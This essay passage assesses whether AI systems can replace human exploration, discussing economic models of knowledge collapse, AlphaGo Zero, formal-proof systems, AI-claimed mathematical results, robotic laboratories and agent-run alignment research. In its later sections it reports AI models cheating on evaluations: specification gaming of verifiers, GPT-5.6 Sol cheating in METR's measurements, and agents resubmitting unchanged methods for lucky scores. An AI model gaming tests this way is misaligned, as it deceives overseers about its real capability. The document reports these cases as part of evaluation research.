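Acemoglu and colleagues relax that restriction in an extension on synthetic data. They use the term broadly, for any data that AI systems generate without human effort. It covers the manufactured examples that Sutton dislikes, but also self-play and proofs checked by a computer, which he and Silver would call experience. The extension adds a synthetic signal with precision $s$:

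$$\frac{1}{X'} = \frac{1}{X+h+s} + d.$$

A steady state is a value of $X$ that reproduces itself, so that $X' = X$. Writing $t = h+s$ for the total signal, this gives

$$X = \frac{-t + \sqrt{t^2 + 4t/d}}{2}.$$

With a drift of 0.1 and fixed effort, $X$ settles at 2.70 if people supply a signal of 1 and AI systems supply nothing. The arithmetic can be checked by starting at 2.70. Adding the signal of 1 gives 3.70, whose reciprocal is 0.27. Adding the drift gives 0.37, whose reciprocal is 2.70.

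Suppose people then withdraw most of their effort, so the human signal falls to 0.1. The table shows what happens with and without a synthetic signal of 2. The last column uses the model's standard of success, an estimate within one unit of the truth.

| Human signal | Synthetic signal | Long-run precision | Chance of a good enough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.70 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 3.65 | 94% |
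| 0.1 | 0 | 0.95 | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 4.18 | 96% |

The same drop in human exploration does harm only in the domain where AI systems don't make up for it. Where they do, the community knows more than it did before they arrived. It would know slightly more if people had continued exploring, but even if they stopped altogether, precision would fall only from 3.65 to 3.58. Where AI systems add nothing, the chance of a good enough estimate falls from 90% to 67%. The true gap between the domains would be wider, because effort isn't really fixed. People put in less when general knowledge is scarce and more when it is plentiful.

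Drift also limits precision, which can never exceed 10 when the drift is 0.1, however strong the signals are. With no drift, the equation becomes $X' = X + h + s$, so every signal adds permanently to what the community knows. If people stop exploring a field without drift, progress slows but nothing already known is lost.

Proposition 15 in the paper gives the general result. With any positive synthetic signal, meaning AI discoveries that everybody can use, general knowledge no longer falls to zero. More accurate personal advice from AI still reduces both general knowledge and human effort, but a stronger synthetic signal increases both, which partly offsets the harm. Effort rises in the model because discoveries make it more rewarding for people to work out their own case.

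Acemoglu and colleagues assume in Proposition 15 that synthetic data can't fully replace human-generated knowledge. This is the point in dispute, so the proposition is not an argument against the replacement claim. Nothing in the equation itself makes people irreplaceable, because it adds the precision of the two signals, and a unit of synthetic precision counts the same as a unit of human precision. In the example, a synthetic signal of 0.9 would make up for the whole human withdrawal. Adding the signals is correct only if their errors are independent, and AI systems trained on the same data may share errors.

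The outcome therefore depends on the size of the synthetic signal, which Acemoglu and colleagues take as given. They expect it to be large in games, searches for algorithms and formal proofs, where AI systems can produce something new because a program can check each result. Where checking is slow or expensive, they consider their main model, which has no synthetic signal, a reasonable approximation. They warn that training models on their own unchecked output can make matters worse.

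Le measured this kind of damage by training a simple word-predicting program on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then training each new version on text from the previous one. After twelve rounds, four in five of the rarer words had disappeared from the training text. About half of those words survived if a tenth of each new training text came from the original book, and 86% survived if half did. The program's text was evidence only about its own earlier output, so in the equation it contributes nothing to $s$, however much of it there is.

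*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) reaches a compatible result by modeling people who choose between doing a task themselves and leaving it to an AI. If training on AI-generated output doesn't make the AI worse, its arrival never lowers social welfare. If such training makes the AI much worse, and people would otherwise have found the task worth the effort, a mixture of human work and AI use develops that always leaves society worse off. The paper calls such tasks "poetry".

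### Is the AI's contribution really zero?

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that Acemoglu and colleagues assume AI systems only recycle general knowledge. Their counterexample is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and whose predictions biologists everywhere can use. They write a simplified version of the model in which the stock of general knowledge $G$ changes according to

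$$G' = (1-\delta)G + \lambda E + \gamma A.$$

A fraction $\delta$ of the stock of general knowledge becomes obsolete each period. People's average effort $E$ replenishes the stock at a rate $\lambda$, and the AI's output $A$ adds to it at a rate $\gamma$. Kallel and El Louadi argue that $\gamma$ is plainly above zero, and that if $\gamma$ is large enough, better AI increases general knowledge instead of eroding it.

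Kallel and El Louadi are right about the main model, but the synthetic-data extension already accounts for their point, since $s$ plays the same role as $\gamma A$. Another extension models an AI that helps people pool what they have learned, which is close to Kallel and El Louadi's further suggestion that AI could help a developer turn a one-off fix into documentation. Even in this case, Acemoglu and colleagues find that sufficiently accurate advice destroys general knowledge unless pooling improves fast enough as the advice gets more accurate.

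The objection is partly right about how the synthetic-data extension treats progress. Proposition 15 covers the case where personal advice becomes more accurate while the synthetic signal stays the same. In practice, the same advances may improve both, and Kallel and El Louadi let the AI's contribution grow with its accuracy. The overall effect could then be positive or negative, depending on whether the synthetic signal grows faster than the human signal shrinks. This could easily differ between programming and medicine.

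AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories. Its predictions extend those observations to new cases but add no new observations, so it is not a clear-cut example of AI exploration. The predictions are still valuable general knowledge, but a field that relied on them entirely would have trouble noticing where they are wrong.

Kallel and El Louadi also point out that nobody has measured how sharply people cut their effort when AI gives good advice, though the threat of collapse depends on it. They expect this to vary, because doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect, while someone who only wants a working spreadsheet may stop learning as soon as a chatbot can fix it. They cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that the number of questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter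 in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. The drop fits the model, but the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count it.

However, one of the tests Kallel and El Louadi propose would be misleading. They say the model predicts that AI advice will eventually deteriorate because it draws on the same shrinking stock of knowledge. In the formal model, the accuracy of advice is fixed, so general knowledge can collapse while the advice stays excellent, and steady advice would not refute the model. A better test from their list compares how much general knowledge AI systems add in a field with how much people have stopped adding. This is also the most direct test of the replacement claim in that field.

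### One world that everybody can observe

Both models assume a single state of the world that people and AI systems can observe alike. In the simulation, one behaviour is best for all 1,000 people, and the AI's attempts either find it or don't. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that this is highly simplistic, since societies are diverse and a single average hides who understands what. In their model, the AI may be less accurate than a person, but there is nothing that only a person could find out.

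Acemoglu and colleagues allow people to differ by giving each person their own context. But that context is a measurable fact, and the AI can measure it without any effort from the person. The synthetic signal is also about exactly the same quantity that people are trying to learn.

This is a fair description when the question is what caused a software bug, but it is much less plausible when the question is whether people will enjoy a new dish. Suppose developers train an AI system on old restaurant reviews and count its predictions as a synthetic signal of 2. The equation would then give a precision of 3.65, but the correct figure is 0.95 because the predictions contain no new observations.

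In their investment example, Acemoglu and colleagues remark that people who study finance come to recognise their own needs and form their preferences along the way. But in the equations, an investor's tolerance for risk is a number that exists before she has learned anything. If she finds out how she feels about losses only by losing money, or if the loss changes how she feels, an AI system has nothing to measure until after the loss.

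## What AI systems have found in games, mathematics and code

The best evidence that AI systems' own experiments can replace independent human exploration comes from games, mathematics and code, where a program can check each result. The evidence from Go is almost ten years old, but most of the evidence from mathematics dates from 2026, and mathematicians still disagree about how significant it is.

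### Learning Go without human games

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), started from random play. It has a neural network that takes in a position and produces a probability $p(a)$ for each possible move $a$, along with an estimate $v$ of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeats four steps:

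1. The program searches ahead from the current position, using the network to decide which continuations are worth examining. The search yields better probabilities $\pi(a)$, because a move that looked good at first may turn out to lose stones ten moves later.
2. The program picks a move according to $\pi$ and continues in this way, playing both sides, until the game ends. The rules determine the winner, which gives $z = 1$ for a win or $z = -1$ for a loss.
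3. Training adjusts the network to bring $p$ closer to $\pi$ and $v$ closer to $z$. Apart from a small technical term, it does this by reducing

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a).$$

4. The improved network guides the search in the next games, so the search finds better moves, and these become the new targets.

In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. During training, it rediscovered opening sequences that professionals had developed over centuries, and it came to prefer some variations unknown to them. AlphaZero soon applied the same method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and beat the strongest existing programs.

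People supplied the rules, including how to decide who won, and designed the network and the search. The program proposed and played every move and learned from the result. The weak form of the replacement claim has been true since 2017 for the question of which moves win at Go.

After superhuman Go programs appeared, professional players made significantly better decisions and played novel moves more often, and these moves became associated with better play. Shin and colleagues (2023) report this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, based on more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They measured a move's quality by using a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's own choice, which required generating 58 billion game patterns that never occurred.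 They counted a move as novel if nobody had played it earlier in the records.

Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore. But some of the novel moves may have come from the programs, because a move learned from a program still counts as novel the first time a professional plays it. And since a program judged the quality of the moves, the study can't show that people found anything the programs had missed. It suggests, though, that people may go on exploring a field where nobody needs their discoveries.

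### Proofs and programs that a computer can check

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, gives mathematics something like the rules of Go. A move might be to split a problem into two cases, after which Lean shows what remains to be proved. When nothing remains, the proof is complete, regardless of anyone's opinion of it.

AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's main example, learned in this setting. To generate its 100 million proofs, it needed many problems to practise on. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations could be wrong without doing much harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement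 that the system can try to prove or disprove.

The loop then resembles AlphaZero's. AlphaProof searches for a proof or a refutation, Lean accepts or rejects it, and training makes AlphaProof more likely to use the steps in accepted proofs. In the next round, the system can settle harder statements, whose proofs become new training material. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. Google DeepMind (2024) equated this with a silver medal. AI systems have since moved on from competition problems, whose answers the organisers already know, to problems that nobody had solved.

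Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, searches for programs instead of proofs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a process modelled on natural selection. A language model changes some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. This works for many mathematical questions because a program can construct an object, such as an arrangement of points, and the evaluator can measure it. One early result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work, needed 49.

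The same process can improve practical software. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to software that performs calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. A programmer writes instructions, starting code and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve then compiles and scores each new version, keeping only the best correct ones. It can divide the programs into separate populations, so that an early success in one doesn't crowd out different approaches in another. Other developers can use the method too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

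Writing the evaluator can take a lot of work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve proposed and ran the programs, but people had to work out what should count as success, and often they learned what they should have asked for only after seeing early results.

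### Problems that nobody had solved

A problem listed as open is a better test of discovery than a competition problem, as long as nobody has solved it. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the solutions were already in published papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, hadn't come across. GPT-5 had found those solutions, which was useful social learning rather than discovery.

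A year later, there are plenty of real examples. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *About FrontierMath*, by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, treats such results as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. An existence proof is enough to support the weak form of the replacement claim. OpenAI published more results in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, though experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

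Announcements like these are weak evidence of how often AI systems succeed, because companies choose what to announce. Epoch AI therefore asked Bloom to pick the most interesting and difficult of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, and he chose 68. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the results for five models. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. The models could use a collection of mathematics papers but not the internet. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

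Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, which brought the total to five problems solved for more than $220,000 of computing. One of the additional three is the first problem in Bloom's catalogue. It concerns sets of whole numbers like 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two different selections add up to the same total. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of $n$ numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved this in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384. Its 172 attempts at other problems all failed.

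Astra's two solutions out of 68 probably understate what it could find, because it had to formalise each proof in Lean as well as find it. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because nobody had yet formalised a deep result that it relied on. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

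That release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) calculate in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published work on 372. Of those 372, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63%, or about 6% of all the problems posed, and to have solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results come with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

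OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and corrected 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven relevant, and only one had been checked in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some unformalised proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) also quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts AI slop, and Michael Douglas of Harvard, who saw the start of a new era. These opinions are compatible, because even if half the release were worthless, it would still contain more new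 mathematics than any AI system had produced a year earlier.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. These would also help in judging the replacement claim, since they would show where people are still needed. Several mathematicians suspect that the model itself posed some of the more specialised questions, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI didn't reply when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model has begun to choose its own problems, which people still did for AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve.

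One of the formally checked results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the important zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. If it is true, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved this for any bound below 1.

Six weeks later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the whole hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes a different division of labour from that in the OpenAI release. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and found a substitute for a technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Claude supplied crucial later steps, and Alpöge said it "far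 outpaced me" near the end. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library, and the organisation that develops Lean both endorsed the proof the next day. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

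### What a checked proof leaves open

The proof checker Lean can confirm that an argument proves a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the problem they meant. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five physicists examined it for about two weeks before declaring themselves satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean addressed the right question, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

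The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but a mathematician who studied the paper to learn why the result holds would be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

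The Riemann proof is an extreme case, with about 17 million lines of code and a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge says that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the Financial Times that one of OpenAI's October results had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). In the same article, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College says that the purpose of mathematics has always included building structures and understanding them, as well as proving results.

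A correct formal proof would settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and nobody would have to repeat the work, because theorems don't go out of date. Mathematicians who want to know why it is true would still have most of the work ahead of them, although an AI system might help with the explanation too. Caraiani's point therefore limits the replacement claim for mathematics to finding out which statements are true, but doesn't refute it.

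Caraiani also calls the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. The Yang-Mills proof likewise extends a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of that problem, believes ten Balabans would have completed the proof by the 1990s. In his view, the model supplied effort that was scarce among people, in a direction Balaban had already found. He guesses that the second half of the problem, which has no such programme, is still "pretty far off".

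AI systems may make such programmes rarer. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. Mathematicians then have a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. This resembles the loss of general knowledge in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, except that people might keep exploring but stop sharing what they find.

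### New solutions or likelier ones

The AI systems that produced these results began by learning from human text. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning then lets a model find solutions it couldn't find before, or only makes it quicker to produce solutions it could already find.

They often use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

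$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts (its pass@1) has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (its pass@100). If training raises the 2% to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but someone with a verifier could have got the same solution from the model before that training by sampling it enough times.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts at each problem, but the untrained models did better when allowed many. To see how this can happen, suppose an untrained model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, and training raises that chance to 60% on seven of them but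 lowers it to zero on the other three. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 42% of the problems on average and the untrained model 2%. With 100 attempts, the trained model solves about 70% and the untrained model about 87%.

Yue and colleagues also found that the untrained models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. They conclude that the training sharpens existing abilities and narrows the range of what a model tries. In their tests, distillation, in which one model learns from the output of a stronger one, did add new ways of reasoning.

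Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected later in 2025 that pass@k overstates the ability of untrained models, because they may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In one popular competition, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. When Wen and colleagues counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the trained models kept their advantage. The objection is weaker for programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes a whole set of tests.

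Other researchers dispute how general the finding is. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, in *ProRL* (2025), trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It then solved some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt they gave it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title. A curriculum is a sequence of training tasks, usually from easy to hard, and it could help a model learn to solve problems that it would otherwise almost never solve. For example, if a proof needs five steps and a model has a 1% chance of getting each one right, it will complete the proof about once in ten billion attempts and almost never earn a reward. If easier problems first teach it to get each step right half the time, it will complete the proof in about 3% of attempts.

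In that example, training has only made familiar steps more likely, yet the model can now find a proof that was out of reach. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's first, random games could in principle have contained any sequence of legal moves, including all the brilliant ones it played later. It still discovered those moves, because being able to produce a solution once in a billion attempts is not the same as having it.

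Yue and colleagues' result is still informative, because they allowed realistic numbers of attempts and because a narrower range of ideas is a drawback in an explorer. But it is weak evidence on whether AI systems can discover things. AlphaEvolve can find new programs with a language model that doesn't learn from the search, because its evaluator keeps the rare good variations and discards the rest. The models Yue and colleagues tested were also much weaker than those of late 2026. OpenAI hasn't released the model behind its October results, so outsiders can't run the same comparison on it.

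### When the verifier is wrong

These results all depend on how they are checked, so the specification gaming that Byrnes describes is a danger here too. Suppose an evaluator is meant to reward arrangements of points that are all at least one unit apart, but it rounds distances to three decimal places. The winning arrangement may then fit in an extra point by placing some points 0.9996 apart, and it will look like a new record until someone measures the distances more precisely.

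Epoch AI took precautions against this in its test on Erdős problems. The model works in one sealed environment and the proof checker runs in another. The checker accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the statement that Epoch AI supplied, without extra assumptions. People still have to get the statements right, so Bloom reviewed those that an AI system had translated into Lean.

Tests for ordinary software are usually much easier to cheat. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, met this problem in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. METR's estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated, and it did not consider them robust.

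## Experiments run by AI systems in laboratories and research

A computer can check a proof, but finding out whether a chemical will protect yeast from acid requires growing the yeast. Several research groups have connected AI systems to robots that do this kind of work, in what they call self-driving laboratories.

The idea of AI systems running their own experiments is older than today's language models. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* traces it to Adam, a "robot scientist" whose design dates from 2004. Adam generated hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with laboratory robots, and people later confirmed its conclusions by hand. Its successor, Eve, identified an anticancer compound in 2015 that might also work against malaria. Both machines handled only a narrow range of experiments. Language models make it easier to turn many kinds of hypothesis into robot instructions.

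### A closed loop with yeast

A laboratory runs in a closed loop when the results of one experiment help determine the next. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe such a loop at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden:

1. **Hypothesis.** The system starts with about 60,000 facts about yeast from public databases, such as which gene deletions make it more sensitive to lithium. One program searches them for patterns, and a statistical model links the patterns to the amounts of amino acids that biologists have measured in yeast cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses. One of them was that extra arginine, an amino acid, would help yeast withstand lithium.
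2. **Design.** Language-model agents turn the hypothesis into an experiment that the laboratory can carry out with its own chemicals and machines. Each experiment includes a control, usually a different amino acid that shouldn't have the same effect.
3. **Robot run.** Robots mix the liquids and grow the yeast with different doses.
4. **Measurement.** Instruments track the yeast's growth and then measure the chemicals inside the cells.
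5. **Update.** Software analyses the results and stores them, including the failures, so later hypotheses can draw on them.

The laboratory tested eight hypotheses. Growth changed in the predicted direction in three cases, in the opposite direction in three, and very little in two. For example, arginine made caffeine more toxic to yeast, as the system had predicted, but didn't protect yeast from lithium.

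An experiment with formic acid shows how the update step works. The amino acid glutamate didn't affect the yeast as predicted, so the system looked for other chemicals in the cells that were associated with better growth. In the next experiment, aminoadipate, the highest-ranked chemical the laboratory had in stock, partly protected yeast from the acid. Brunnsåker and colleagues believe nobody had shown this before, but they advise some caution because each substance is highly toxic to yeast on its own. If either one nearly stops growth, adding the other can't reduce it much further, which can look like protection.

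A ninth hypothesis concerned the amino acid proline. An earlier run had used proline as a control, and the stored data contradicted the hypothesis, so no new experiment was needed.

This system is an individual learner in Rogers' sense, at least about yeast. The cells' growth can contradict what the databases imply, and the system changes what it tests next. But its starting facts came from biologists, and Brunnsåker and colleagues included only properties their laboratory could work with. People also prepared stock solutions, sometimes carried plates between machines, moved files between unconnected computers, and checked the proposed experiments for safety. According to Brunnsåker and colleagues, people didn't need to contribute any ideas beyond setting the system's scope and limits.

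### Proteins, DNA and crystals

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger search, which Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The goal was to make a fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible using cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, various chemicals and lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria). GPT-5 designed plates with 78 different mixtures each, robots in Boston prepared them, and an instrument measured how brightly each mixture glowed. GPT-5 then used the results to design more plates.

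In six months, the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, set by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal" in the Scientific American article *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

GPT-5 achieved only part of the saving. A litre of the new mixture costs about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the old one, and yields 27% more protein. Lysate and DNA accounted for over 90% of the old cost, and the new mixture contains less of both. However, the robots added the same volume of lysate and of DNA to every well, following procedures that Ginkgo's staff had written. GPT-5 found combinations of the cheaper chemicals that produced more protein from these amounts. Halfway through the project, people improved the lysate and changed the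 DNA. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access and a preprint describing the Stanford record. Performance then jumped, but nobody can say how much each change contributed.

GPT-5 still made useful suggestions of its own, proposing several of the chemicals important to the Stanford result before it received the preprint. It may have known from its training text that these chemicals were promising, but only the experiments could show how much of each to use.

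In some rounds, another language model played the part of a senior scientist and scored GPT-5's designs before the robots tested them. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with high scores and others from designs with low scores. Smith and colleagues don't consider this conclusive, but it fits Silver and Sutton's warning about judging an idea before seeing its consequences. Physical trials also made some mistakes obvious. GPT-5 once converted units incorrectly, and the robots filled a whole plate with only glucose and ribose, which produced no protein.

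The best mixtures may not work as well for other proteins. When Smith and colleagues used one of theirs to make twelve other proteins, they could detect only nine.

*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, a preprint by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), introduced AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that takes over more of the planning. Its agents search the literature, choose reagents, write the procedure and the code for the machines, and analyse the results. 中村 (2026) reports in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that the published version coordinated more than 20 instruments to store digital data in DNA and read it back. This took 11,382 machine operations, and the system recovered the data without error. People still restocked the chemicals and maintained the machines. The result is unusually easy to judge because a computer can compare the recovered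 data with the original.

PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University, works on crystals a few billionths of a metre thick that might be useful in light detectors. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, it ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free crystals brighter. Each reaction takes place in a small moving droplet. The system measures the light from the product and adjusts the proportions of the ingredients, the temperature or the reaction time for the next droplet. Scientists chose the ingredients and the property to improve.

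In 2023, researchers reported that a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts that a correction followed after other scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. An instrument can measure brightness, but it can't determine by itself whether a material is new, because someone has to compare the sample with everything that people have made before and decide which differences matter.

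### Handing over a whole research project

Research on AI is easier to automate because most of its experiments run on computers. Anthropic has tested this with agents that try to correct bad behaviour in other models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's false beliefs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave ten such problems to teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent reads the literature, proposes a training method, trains a small model for about half an hour and receives a score. It then keeps trying for up to 48 hours.

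The score is based on several tests of the same problem. For each test, it measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the training has closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}.$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents have to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ fractions. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one test and 50% on another but none on a third scores zero overall. This makes it harder to do well by exploiting a weakness in one test.

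For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring methods also improved the models on a test the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 attempts and excluded the 2.4% that involved cheating. In some of the excluded attempts, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their methods after seeing the results and the people couldn't.

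The number of attempts also favoured the agents. Their result was the best of roughly 150, compared with about four human ideas per problem. If all methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would be expected to score about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four only about one. This makes the agents' lead over the researchers look larger than it is, though it doesn't account for the improvements on the unseen test.

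In a fairer experiment, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the results. This suggests that agents can choose their own direction when they get a score for how well it worked. It doesn't show that they can do without human ideas altogether, since the agents in both groups had read the same papers by human researchers.

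Many research questions have no score for judging an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers and asked agents to write their own papers on them. The questions were about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and how to detect when the data given to a model differ from the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

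The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired failing computers without help, although people fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents. The agents' initial ideas resembled those the human researchers had started with. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main failing was giving up on good ideas too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dropped all its early approaches within 14 hours, after small tests, and then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called that conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half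 of their $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. However, many of the faults, such as drawing a general conclusion from a few weak tests, don't depend on taste. A repeat of the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, though that agent ran out of money in just over two days. The result describes the agents of mid-2026 and may already be out of date, since more capable models, including GPT-6 Astra, have appeared.

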